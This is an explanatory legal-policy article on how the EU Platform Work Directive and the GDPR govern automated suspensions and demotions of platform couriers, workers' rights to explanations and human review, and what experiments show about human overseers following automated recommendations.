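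Under the directive, the platform broke the human decision rule at 02:00, when software suspended the account. The rule makes no exception for urgent cases or short suspensions. If the employee studies the file at 09:00 and keeps the account closed, a human has decided on the suspension from then on, but software still decided on the first seven hours.

| What happens | GDPR, Article 22 | Directive, Article 10(5) |
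|---|---|---|
| Software locks the account at 02:00 | Unlawful if the effect is significant and no exception applies | Unlawful |
| An employee studies the file at 09:00 and reopens the account | Can count as the human intervention that the exceptions require | The first seven hours remain a breach |
| An employee studies the file at 09:00 and keeps the account locked | The decision is no longer solely automated | A human has decided from 09:00 |
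| An employee clicks "confirm" at 09:00 without opening the file | Probably still solely automated | Probably still a breach, but untested |
| Software alerts a night-shift employee, who checks the file and locks the account at 02:10 | Not solely automated | Lawful |

The platform could object that the lock is only a temporary hold that prepares the real decision at 09:00. But a suspension is temporary by nature, and the directive names it separately from termination. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union also relied on recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure". The platform could also argue that a human decided months earlier, when an engineer set the software to lock any account above a certain fraud score. But a person wrote every such rule at some point, so every automated suspension would then be a human decision and Article 10(5) would have no effect.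 The article also refers to the account of *a person* performing platform work, so the human presumably has to decide about that person.

The practical case for instant locks is stronger than these legal arguments. A thief who takes over a courier's account can empty it in minutes. A driver who has just attacked a passenger may pick up another before an employee finishes reading the report. In such cases, a rule that makes software wait for a human decision puts couriers or passengers at risk.

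Many of these emergencies involve a human from the start, though. A passenger who reports an assault usually wants to reach a person, and an agent on an emergency line can lock the driver's account during the call. The directive does not require a long investigation before a suspension, so the agent can act on a credible report and investigate further afterwards. If a courier's account is stolen, software could log out the unfamiliar device and ask for a new password. That arguably restricts the thief and not the courier, as long as the courier can get back in quickly. If she has to wait until morning for someone to verify her identity, the platform has in effect suspended her.

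The case is weakest for ordinary fraud, which is what the Dutch authority dealt with. The platform loses money when a driver takes a detour, but it can usually recover the money or withhold a disputed sum once a person has checked the trip. False alarms harm the courier, and they can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 10,000 couriers work one night and 20 of them are committing fraud. Software that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags only 1% of the honest couriers would lock about 118 accounts, around 100 of them belonging to honest people.

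At ten minutes per case, checking 118 alerts takes just under 20 hours, which three employees can cover in an eight-hour night shift. A platform with 10,000 couriers at work can afford that. A small platform would have far fewer alerts, but it would still need somebody on call all night, which costs more per courier.

Governments can do little to soften the rule. Article 26 lets them adopt provisions more favourable to platform workers, and an exception for automatic locks would be less favourable. Article 28 allows collective agreements to depart from some of the directive's rules, but not from Article 10. The main flexibility is in the penalties, which under Article 24 must be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the infringement. A platform that locks out a suspected attacker for five minutes while it wakes up an employee has probably broken the rule, but it should face a much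 smaller penalty than one that leaves honest couriers locked out until the office opens. An emergency exception, limited to perhaps 15 minutes, would have been a cleaner solution, but the legislators didn't include one.

### Approving a queue with one click

A platform can keep its automatic system almost unchanged and still have a human formally take every decision, if an employee approves the software's queue of suspensions one by one or all with a single click.

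Approving all the cases at once is hard to defend, because the employee has not made a decision about any particular courier. Approving them individually but very fast is harder to judge. In a 2025 draft on meaningful human intervention, the Dutch data protection authority argued that human assessors need real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land. The draft concerns the GDPR, but a court could reasonably expect the same of a human who has to "take" a decision under the directive.

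The approval rate can mislead an outsider trying to judge how carefully employees review the software's suggestions. If the software is right 97% of the time, a careful employee will approve about 97% of its suggestions, and so will a careless one who rejects a few at random. A rate of exactly 100% over thousands of cases would be suspicious, but a slightly lower rate is by itself weak evidence of either careful or careless review.

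The outcomes of couriers' complaints are more revealing. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 suspensions in a month, and employees approve 990 and reject 10. Later, 200 of the suspended couriers ask for a review, and a second team finds that 80 of them did nothing wrong. The first team caught 10 wrong suspensions and missed at least 80, so it stopped no more than one in nine. Some of the 80 couriers may have supplied evidence that was not in the file at first, and those cases should not count against the first team. But if the reviewers mostly used data that the platform already had, the first check was close to the symbolic act that the Amsterdam court rejected.

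The time spent on a case is also useful evidence. An employee who spends 15 seconds on a case cannot read a week of delivery records, whatever her training. She may be able to confirm something simple in that time, such as an expired licence, so a fixed minimum time for every case would make little sense. The platform should instead be able to show that the time was enough for the type of decision. It also has to give her the records, because more time will not help her if her screen contains only a name, a score and two buttons. Even when people have better evidence in front of them, they tend to follow a machine's recommendation.

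A platform's incentives can also discourage an employee from using her formal authority to reject the software's suggestions. The platform might require her to write a justification when she rejects a suggestion, but not when she approves one. It might also count a rejection against her if the courier later turns out to have committed fraud, but not count wrongful suspensions she approved. Article 10(2) protects staff who have the function of oversight and evaluation from adverse treatment, but the platform may not have formally given her that function.

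### Demotion without a suspension

A platform can also leave a courier's account open but send her almost no work. Suppose a courier normally receives 60 orders a week. Her average rating then drops slightly, the software ranks her below most other riders, and she starts receiving six a week. The platform doesn't notify her of the change, so she may think it is a quiet month.

In *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, Wang (2026) describes the same problem on freelance marketplaces. Upwork, for example, gives each freelancer a "Job Success Score", which affects her position in clients' searches and her chances of new projects. Wang cites 2019 research by Alex Wood and colleagues, who found that ratings and rankings steered work away from lower-rated freelancers. Some stayed on the platform while their livelihoods were under threat. The number of people affected is unknown. A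 2026 survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority covered 3,830 platform workers in 15 EU countries and found that 43% faced a combination of surveillance, competitive incentives and limited freedom over their work. But as Wang points out, the survey used a convenience sample and did not measure how changes in ranking affect income.

Whether a human must decide on such a demotion depends on the phrase "equivalent detriment". The courier can argue that this phrase refers to the measure's effect on her, not the platform's name for it. Losing nine orders out of ten hurts her about as much as a suspension, and far more than a ban on cash orders, which would clearly count as a restriction.

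The platform has a good reply, because the definition of an automated decision-making system lists access to work assignments separately from the restriction, suspension or termination of an account. In Article 10(5), the legislators mentioned only the account and the contractual relationship, which suggests that they did not want a human to approve the allocation of work. A large platform distributes thousands of orders an hour and could not operate if an employee had to decide on each one.

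Both sides can be right, depending on the kind of demotion. Sending one order to the nearest rider is not equivalent to a suspension. But if a platform's rule removes everyone rated below 4.5 from the lunchtime pool for a month, the software is excluding identifiable people for a fixed period. That is very hard to distinguish from a restriction, and a court should probably treat it as one.

Gradual exclusion is the hardest to catch. A courier whose rank drops slightly might lose two orders, which lowers her activity score, and then lose three more the next week. No single step has an effect equivalent to a suspension, and there may be no single decision that a human could have taken. Governments could address this with the more specific rules that Article 28 allows, for instance by requiring an employee to examine the case whenever a courier's offers fall by more than half for two weeks while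 similar couriers' offers stay stable. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and a platform could keep its demotions just below it, but the rule would at least make total exclusion visible.

A demotion is also hard to prove, because fewer orders can also result from lower demand, a change in the courier's availability or customers' choices, and only the platform has the data to separate these causes. Wang suggests records that link changes in ranking or eligibility to dates, job categories and the work available at the time, so that a reviewer can compare similar periods. The directive does not expressly require such records, but its duties of oversight and explanation can apply to the ranking if it significantly affects couriers, even when no human has to approve it.

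The GDPR may be more useful here than Article 10(5). In its 2023 rulings on Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated several other practices as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The drivers could therefore ask about the logic behind them. WIE International, a foundation that represents drivers, now wants a Dutch court to go further. It claims in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software decide which driver gets a ride and how much the driver earns from it, and that none of the exceptions applies. The last point may be the hardest to win, because Uber can argue that it could not match passengers with nearby drivers in seconds if a person had to approve every ride.

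## Explanations, contact persons and review on request

A courier who has lost her account, or most of her orders, can hardly challenge the decision until she knows why it was made. Articles 9 and 11 of the EU directive entitle her to information before and after a sanction, and to a correction if the decision infringed her rights. Suppose she works in a country that has transposed the directive (Stawiska counted only four that did so on time), and a delivery platform suspends her account on 1 March. Its software flagged her for faking deliveries, and an employee read the file and agreed.

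### Notice before a sanction and reasons on the day

The platform's duty to inform her starts long before 1 March. By her first working day, Article 9 requires it to give her a written document about the automated systems that directly affect her. The document has to cover:

- what the systems monitor, including customers' ratings, and who receives the data;
- which kinds of decision they take or support;
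- the main parameters, their relative importance and how her own data or behaviour influence the decisions;
- the grounds for suspending an account, refusing payment and similar measures.

The worker automatically gets concise information about the platform's automated systems, and detailed information about all relevant systems if she asks. The platform must also inform her before making a change that affects working conditions, the organisation of work or performance monitoring. Workers' representatives receive the detailed information before the platform starts using a system.

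A platform might describe its grounds as "fraud or other breaches of our terms", which would be accurate but nearly useless, and the duty to disclose the main parameters requires more. The platform could explain that its software compares the location of a courier's phone with the customer's address, and that this comparison counts for more than customers' complaints. Article 9 does not expressly require exact thresholds. Platforms have a fair reason to withhold them, since a dishonest courier who knows that the software does not flag mismatches under 300 metres could stop 290 metres from the address and avoid detection.

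Article 9 also lets her take her work data elsewhere, including her ratings and reviews. The platform must provide free tools for this and send the data directly to another company if she asks. That could help her find work while her account is closed, although a rival platform does not have to consider her old ratings.

The platform must give her a written statement of reasons, whether or not she asks for one, without undue delay and no later than 1 March, the date the suspension takes effect. If it suspended her at 02:00 and sent the reasons at 23:00, it would meet the deadline but struggle to justify the delay, because the employee who made the decision would already have known the reasons for it.

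The courier has a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system takes or supports, and may ask for a review of it. The platform must give written reasons only for decisions with serious consequences and for refusals to pay.

| Decision that software took or supported | Explanation, contact person and review | Written reasons without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting, suspending or terminating her account | Yes | Yes |
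| Refusing to pay €4 for a completed delivery | Yes | Yes |
| Changing her contractual status | Yes | Yes |
| Lowering the rate for all her deliveries | Yes | Probably, because pay is an essential aspect of the contract |
| Sending her 6 orders a week instead of 60 | Yes | Arguably, as a restriction of her account |
| Offering one order to a courier who is closer | Yes, on a literal reading | No |

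The human decision rule probably allows software to refuse a payment as small as the courier's €4, but these rights still require the platform to give the courier written reasons that same day.

For the courier who drops from 60 orders to 6, the recitals are more helpful than the articles. Recital 46 defines restricting an account as any limitation on a person's ability to work through it, including restricted access to "work assignments". This strengthens her claim to written reasons and the argument that a human must decide on a severe demotion. Recital 49 extends the right to an explanation to "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions", which suits a gradual decline in orders that may be hard to trace to one decision. However, recitals guide interpretation but create no rights themselves, and a court would have to set some limit so that not every order that goes to someone else counts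 as a restriction.

Article 11 does not apply to decisions made without any support from an automated decision-making system. If a restaurant owner phones to report a theft and an agent suspends the courier based on that call alone, the directive does not entitle the courier to reasons or a review. Such cases are probably rare, since most agents will check the courier's record first, and that record may include a risk score.

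### A contact person who can discuss the decision

The courier might read in the statement of reasons that she marked three orders as delivered far from the customers' addresses. She remembers that the police had closed a road that evening and that the customers walked out to meet her, so she wants to talk to somebody.

The courier can ask for an oral or written explanation in clear and plain language. The platform must provide it "without undue delay", but Article 11 sets no limit in days. The platform must also designate a contact person with whom she can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision. Recital 49 specifies a human contact person, so a chatbot would not be enough, though a platform could presumably let one answer simple questions as long as the courier can still reach a person.

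Contact persons need the competence, training and authority "necessary to exercise that function". Their function is to discuss and clarify decisions, so this wording does not clearly give them the power to reopen an account. Article 10 explicitly requires overseers to have the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects overseers from dismissal, which Article 11 does not do for contact persons.

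A contact person with no power over the outcome could leave the courier in roughly the same position as many American workers. According to Human Rights Watch's report on US platform work, *The Gig Trap* (2025), workers generally have to dispute a deactivation through the app or by email with call-centre staff who have little authority to reverse it. A contact person should at least be able to see the full file, add the courier's account of the closed road and pass the file to someone who can change the decision. Otherwise the word "authority" seems to add nothing to "competence" and "training".

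### The request for review and its deadlines

The courier can ask for a review without first speaking to the contact person, and Article 11 sets no deadline for her request. Her representatives can make it for her where national law or practice allows. The platform must send her a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" written reply without undue delay, and within two weeks of receiving the request at the latest.

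A reply that merely confirms the decision "after careful consideration" fails that standard. If the courier sent a photograph of the roadblock, an adequate reply would explain why the photograph did or did not change the platform's view of the three deliveries.

Requesting a review does not reopen her account while she waits. If she normally earns €600 a week, asks for a review on 10 March and gets her account back on 24 March, the deadline for the reply, she has lost 23 days of work and almost €2,000.

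If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it promptly and at the latest "within two weeks of the adoption of the decision". On 1 March the platform adopted the decision to suspend her, so the correction was due by 15 March, nine days before the deadline for the reply.

| Date of her request | Reply due by | Correction due by, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 15 March | 15 March |
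| 10 March | 24 March | 15 March |
| 20 March | 3 April | 15 March |

The two deadlines coincide only if she asks on the day of the decision. If she waits until 20 March, the deadline for correcting the decision has already passed. The mismatch can be worse when a decision takes effect some time after it is made. A platform that decides on 1 March to terminate a contract on 31 March should send the reasons promptly, but it has until 31 March at the latest, more than two weeks after the correction was due.

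"The decision" at the end of the sentence seems to mean the original measure, since the sentence uses the same words for that measure elsewhere and Article 11 calls the result of a review a "reply". A platform might argue that it means the decision on the review, which would give the platform two weeks from its reply, until 7 April in the courier's case. That reading would put the steps in a sensible order, but it would also give a platform two more weeks to reopen an account after admitting its mistake. This would be strange, because the sentence begins by requiring the platform to act without delay.

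The literal reading makes more sense if the duty to correct does not depend on a request, and Article 11(3) does not mention one. On this view, the platform has two weeks to find and fix its own unlawful decisions, and the courier's right to a review is an additional safeguard. But a platform can then miss the deadline before it has any reason to suspect a mistake, for example because only the courier knew about the closed road. A court could take that into account when it sets a penalty.

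Recital 49 repeats the two-week limit for the reply but requires correction only "without undue delay", which suggests that the legislators may not have thought the dates through. The safest course for a platform is to check every suspension within two weeks and, if a later review reveals a mistake, to reopen the account immediately. National laws could spell this out, because Article 28 allows more specific rules under Article 11. A law that counted the two weeks from the reply would be riskier, since it would probably give couriers less protection than the directive does. Until a court settles the question, a courier has good reason to request a review on the first day.

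Another condition of the duty to correct is that the decision must infringe the courier's *rights*. Recital 49 gives labour rights, non-discrimination and data protection as examples. A false finding of fraud will usually qualify, because the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, but a harsh decision based on correct facts may not. If the contract of a genuinely self-employed courier allows the platform to suspend anyone who arrives late three times, and she did arrive late three times, the platform may be able to give her a precise reply and leave the suspension in place.

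Where correction is impossible, the platform must offer adequate compensation for the damage. Reopening the account on 24 March does not undo the loss of 23 days' work, so the better reading is that the platform has to pay for that loss. A platform could claim that it owes nothing for those days because reopening an account is nearly always possible. The courier can also seek compensation through the separate right to redress in Article 18.

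### Who carries out the review

Article 11 is headed "Human review", but none of its paragraphs contains the word "human". Paragraph 2 requires "the digital labour platform" to respond to a request for review. Read in isolation, that paragraph would allow the platform to use software to reconsider a suspension and write the reply.

A court is unlikely to accept that reading. The Court of Justice interprets EU law by its context and objectives as well as its wording, and the legislators referred to "human review" in both the heading and recitals 49 and 54. On the day of the transposition deadline, the Commission also listed access to human review of significant decisions among the directive's requirements, as The Brussels Times reported. If software alone rejected the courier's request and kept her account closed, the platform would again face the argument that no human had taken the decision.

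The case for requiring a *different* human is much weaker. Neither the heading nor the recitals mention a second person, so the employee who suspended the courier on 1 March can apparently also answer her request on 24 March. Article 11's requirements of competence, training and authority apply only to contact persons, not to reviewers.

It can be useful for an employee to review her own decision. If it was wrong because a fact was missing, she can change it without embarrassment once the courier supplies evidence such as a photograph. Self-review works badly if she misread the records or did not read them, because she would have to admit her own mistake. A national law could require a second reviewer wherever the platform has another qualified employee. A platform with a single operations manager would need an exception or an outside reviewer, but it would also receive far fewer requests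 than a large one.

### What an explanation has to contain

The directive requires explanations to be transparent and intelligible but does not specify what they must contain. The closest guidance comes from a GDPR case about a mobile phone contract.

An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and withheld further details, citing trade secrecy. According to the judgment, published in full on the legal database BAILII, the score the company disclosed to her actually indicated very good credit. The explanation therefore did not seem to match the assessment that led the operator to refuse her.

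An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had complied, although the company had provided nothing further. CK went to court again. The court's expert considered that CK needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the result. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

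In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must enable her to understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The complexity of a company's system does not excuse it from giving an explanation.

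The Court also suggested that it could be sufficient to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, the platform could tell the courier that its software flagged her because 3 of her 40 deliveries ended far from the customer's address, and that it would not have flagged her for only one such delivery. She would then know that she only has to account for two of the three. But such an explanation can be true and still incomplete. If the software also weighed the age of her account, she might never learn about it, so a platform should name all the main factors before it describes what would have changed the result.

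Trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal. If a company believes an explanation would reveal them, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that national law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. A platform that wants to keep its fraud thresholds confidential would have to submit them for the same assessment if a courier sought an explanation under the GDPR.

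The ruling concerns Article 15 of the GDPR and covers only decisions that are fully automated, so it does not bind anyone interpreting Article 11 of the directive. A court would still have good reason to follow it. Recital 38 describes the directive's rules as more specific protections that add to those in the GDPR, and both laws require explanations that ordinary people can understand. Article 11 also covers decisions that software merely supported. In those cases, the courier needs an explanation of both how the software worked and why the employee agreed with its output.

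CK's case shows why the directive's deadlines matter. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the Court's judgment, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. A courier would have found other work by then. The GDPR right may itself become weaker. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Digital Omnibus would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights at work.

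### How often platforms reverse a deactivation

Reliable figures are scarce. In the Texas survey by Human Rights Watch, nearly half of the deactivated workers said the company eventually cleared them, which gives some idea of what happens where no law like Article 11 applies. That share is based on only 40 of the 127 people in the sample.

A third of the deactivated workers received no explanation, and a majority described the explanation as unclear or "not very" clear. More than a third could not work out how to appeal. Written reasons, a contact person and a right to review should address these problems.

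The survey cannot show how common wrongful deactivation is. Human Rights Watch worked with Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, which hired one platform worker in each of three cities to recruit others online and in places such as restaurants and airports. Between December 2022 and March 2023, 476 people answered at least one question in the online questionnaire. The researchers removed fraudulent, ineligible and outlying responses, and described the sample as unrepresentative. Even in a random sample of 40 people, a share of about half would have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points.

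The likely biases also point in different directions. Workers with a grievance may be more willing to answer a survey that a drivers' association promotes. The survey probably missed some workers who never got their accounts back, because they are harder to find outside a restaurant where couriers collect food. That would make the share of cleared workers look too high. But workers who could not find out how to appeal had little chance of being cleared, even if they had done nothing wrong.

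Counts of successful appeals leave out mistakes that workers do not appeal. Human Rights Watch interviewed one such worker, Sandra C. in Austin. The grocery delivery company Shipt told her that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month, but she took the course because it seemed easier than an appeal. Shipt then deactivated her account for not completing the course, and reopened the account six days later, after she had repeated the course twice.

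Another worker, Lucy M., lost her account with the delivery company Favor because it claimed she had not completed an order. She sent photographs and location data, and Favor reinstated her after a week. That would have met the directive's two-week limits, but by then she had fallen behind on her rent. A fast review limits the damage, but it does not replace the compensation for lost wages that Human Rights Watch recommends.

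European data may not improve much under the directive. Article 17 requires platforms to report how many people work through them, their average hours and income, and their terms and conditions, but not how many accounts they suspend, how many people request a review or how many of those people succeed. A national law could add these figures with little extra work, since platforms already have to record each request to answer it on time. The figures would need careful interpretation. If a platform suspends 1,000 accounts and reverses 80 of the 200 suspensions that couriers contest, it has reversed 40% of the contested suspensions but only 8% of the total, and nobody has checked the other 800.

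### Self-employed people who count as business users

None of the rights in Article 11 apply to "business users", a term from the 2019 regulation on online platforms (Regulation 2019/1150) that probably includes self-employed cleaners with private customers. A freelance translator whose clients are all companies and someone who tags images for a software firm are not business users, because they do not serve consumers. Whether ride-hail drivers are business users depends on how the service works. In 2017, the Court of Justice classified Uber's service in Spain as transport rather than a mere online intermediary, which suggests that drivers on similar terms are not business users. In 2020, it treated an app that only connected passengers with licensed taxi drivers as an online service, so those drivers could be business users. Food couriers fall somewhere between these two cases.

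An employee of the platform does not trade on her own account, so she cannot be a business user. A platform that classifies its couriers as self-employed may therefore avoid the duties of an employer and also be able to argue that Article 11 does not apply. A courier could invoke the directive's presumption of employment, but she would have to contest her status before she could insist on a reply about her account.

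The 2019 regulation gives business users a different set of rights. A platform must give them reasons when it restricts or suspends their access, and it must normally give them reasons and 30 days' notice before it terminates that access. They can also use an internal complaints procedure, though small platforms do not have to offer one. The cleaner therefore gets more warning of a termination than the courier, who may receive the reasons on the day it takes effect. But she has no right to a designated contact person, and the platform must deal with her complaint within a reasonable time rather than within two weeks. Article 9 of the directive still applies to her, so she can find out the main parameters and the grounds for suspension.

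The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would repeal the regulation but keep its definition of a business user, rules on suspension and termination, complaints procedure and national enforcement in force until 31 December 2032. Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands objected in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* that this leaves businesses without any assurance after that date. They want to keep the core protections permanently, including the rules on rankings, which the Commission would drop earlier. They also warned that the complaints procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act is too narrow to replace the existing one, because it covers only illegal content and alleged breaches of a platform's terms.

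If the repeal goes ahead unchanged, Article 11(5) of the directive will refer from 2033 to a definition that is no longer in force. Courts might decide that the exclusion has lapsed, which would give the cleaner the same rights as the courier. They might instead keep applying the old definition, which would leave her without a review under either law. National governments agreed their position on the Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and it now goes to negotiations with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The legislators can still close this gap, most simply by using the Omnibus to amend Article 11(5).

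## What experiments show about people checking automated recommendations

People who oversee the software, decide on suspensions or answer requests for review usually see the software's recommendation before they form their own view. The directive's rules protect couriers only if these people notice the software's mistakes and act on them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It leads people to act on bad advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). An employee might suspend an honest courier because of a high fraud score, or miss a stolen account because the software raised no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. People can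 also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

### Two experiments on biased hiring advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen job applicants. Participants read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good CVs, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants did this once without AI and three times with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models.

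Choosing three people normally meant choosing two from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often white candidates got the majority, with these results for well-paid jobs:

| Simulated AI | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
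| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". The results look worse than that, because participants also followed most of the severely biased recommendations. Even those who called the recommendations poor were swayed by some of them.

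The participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. In 345 of 2,300 trials they picked the unqualified candidate, which suggests that some were barely reading (the researchers excluded those trials). The other four candidates were equally good, so following the AI did not mean choosing a worse one. This is realistic in one respect, because recommending two white men out of four equal candidates is not a visible mistake, and the bias appears only across many decisions. An employee who handles one suspension at a time cannot see such a pattern either, so even a careful one cannot replace the evaluation that Article 10 requires.

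The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The paper lists Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive among the rules it concerns. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or played a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. Participants earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

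One group decided alone, another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but the warning made no difference to how closely participants followed the advice. With either AI, they chose the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time.

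The discriminatory AI still changed the outcome. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The discriminatory AI also biased participants against Italian applicants. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. At 55%, participants were not following the AI blindly, and most would have earned more if they had. The American participants probably followed their AI more closely because their candidates were equally qualified, so almost nothing but the recommendation distinguished them, whereas the European professionals could compare age, education, income and interview scores. But weak reliance did not protect applicants, because a small influence in the same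 direction across thousands of decisions is enough to disadvantage a group.

### Recruiters who improved the software's list

Field data from Denmark are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates to the recruiters, who could use or ignore the list and could also search the CV database themselves.

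The study compared women's chances of selection with men's, so a ratio of 1 means parity. When recruiters used the list, the software's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters' choices closed a little over a quarter of the gap to parity. When the same recruiters then searched the database, the additional people they contacted had a ratio of 0.876. Recruiters who didn't use the list contacted people at a ratio of 0.813.

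Recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to the industry or how difficult the job seemed, so some of these differences may be due to the jobs themselves. The ratio also compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, not just those qualified for the vacancy, and Jobindex does not know who was hired. One of the two authors works at Jobindex.

Still, the recruiters had two advantages that many platform employees lack. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which made it harder for recruiters to act on their prejudices. The recruiters could also look for people the software had missed. An employee who sees only a queue of flagged couriers can reject a false alarm but cannot find fraud that the software missed.

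### Evidence from platforms' own staff

Comparable data on the people who decide about couriers' accounts are hard to find. In *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a presentation to officials in Minnesota, Uber said that the "vast majority" of its decisions on account access involved human reviews. We cannot tell from this statement how often the reviewers disagreed with the software.

Human review can fail even when the reviewers have the authority to reach a different decision. An Australian tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a rider after finding that the company's employees had not considered his view and had focused on his automated customer rating, which had fallen below 85%. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary", the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports.

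There are much larger figures for content moderation, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on complaints. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million internal complaints and fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 17.7 million of them, or 39.1%, according to Maynard, a blogger who analysed their official reports. So a second look can change many decisions, even when platforms review their own. But users mostly complain when they think they have a case, the figures are self-reported, and a deleted post is easier to re-examine than a week of deliveries.

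Outside reviewers reversed an even larger share of decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles such disputes, overturned more than three-quarters of the platform decisions it ruled on between November 2024 and August 2025, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Some of these rulings went to the user by default because the platform never sent the content, so the share overstates how often the platforms were wrong.

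### Why people follow wrong recommendations

The evidence is mixed on time pressure, the most obvious explanation. Everyone in the American hiring experiment had four minutes, so the experiment cannot show the effect of having more time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that earlier findings on time pressure conflict and that its effect may depend on the task.

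Effort and missing knowledge have clearer effects. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. This small extra task made people accept more wrong figures but also reject fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

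Whether participants caught an error depended much more on what they had to know to recognise it. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, even though the rules were on the screen the whole time. Time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy, although a positive link appeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

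These participants checked numbers in tables, and nobody lost work if they were wrong, but the pattern probably also applies to reviews of couriers' accounts. An employee can easily see that a licence has not expired, but may not realise that tall buildings distort location data and make a genuine delivery look fake. Even an employee who knows this cannot catch the error if her screen does not show the location data.

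None of these experiments directly tested fear of blame, though it is a plausible explanation for following automated recommendations. The closest evidence comes from interviews with 13 of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, which could reflect fear or loyalty. The American participants followed the AI even though they had no boss to fear, so removing that fear would not solve the whole problem.

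A reviewer may also share the software's bias, such as a preference for men, and so have little reason to correct it. Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants which kinds of applicant they preferred before showing them any, and these preferences influenced their choices. They wrote that participants followed the discriminatory AI more often when it agreed with them. However, the preferences had about as much influence on people who decided without AI, so the AI does not seem to have given people an excuse to discriminate more.

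### What the directive's conditions could change

Each of Article 10(2)'s conditions for overseers addresses some causes of wrong decisions and leaves others in place:

| Condition | What it could reduce | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Missing errors that require knowledge of the work | Records that are not on the screen |
| Training | Misunderstanding what a score means | Much of the tendency to follow the machine |
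| Authority | Having doubts but no power to act on them | The overseer's own prejudices |
| Protection from dismissal | Fear of punishment for overriding the software | Loyalty to the employer and the extra work of overriding |

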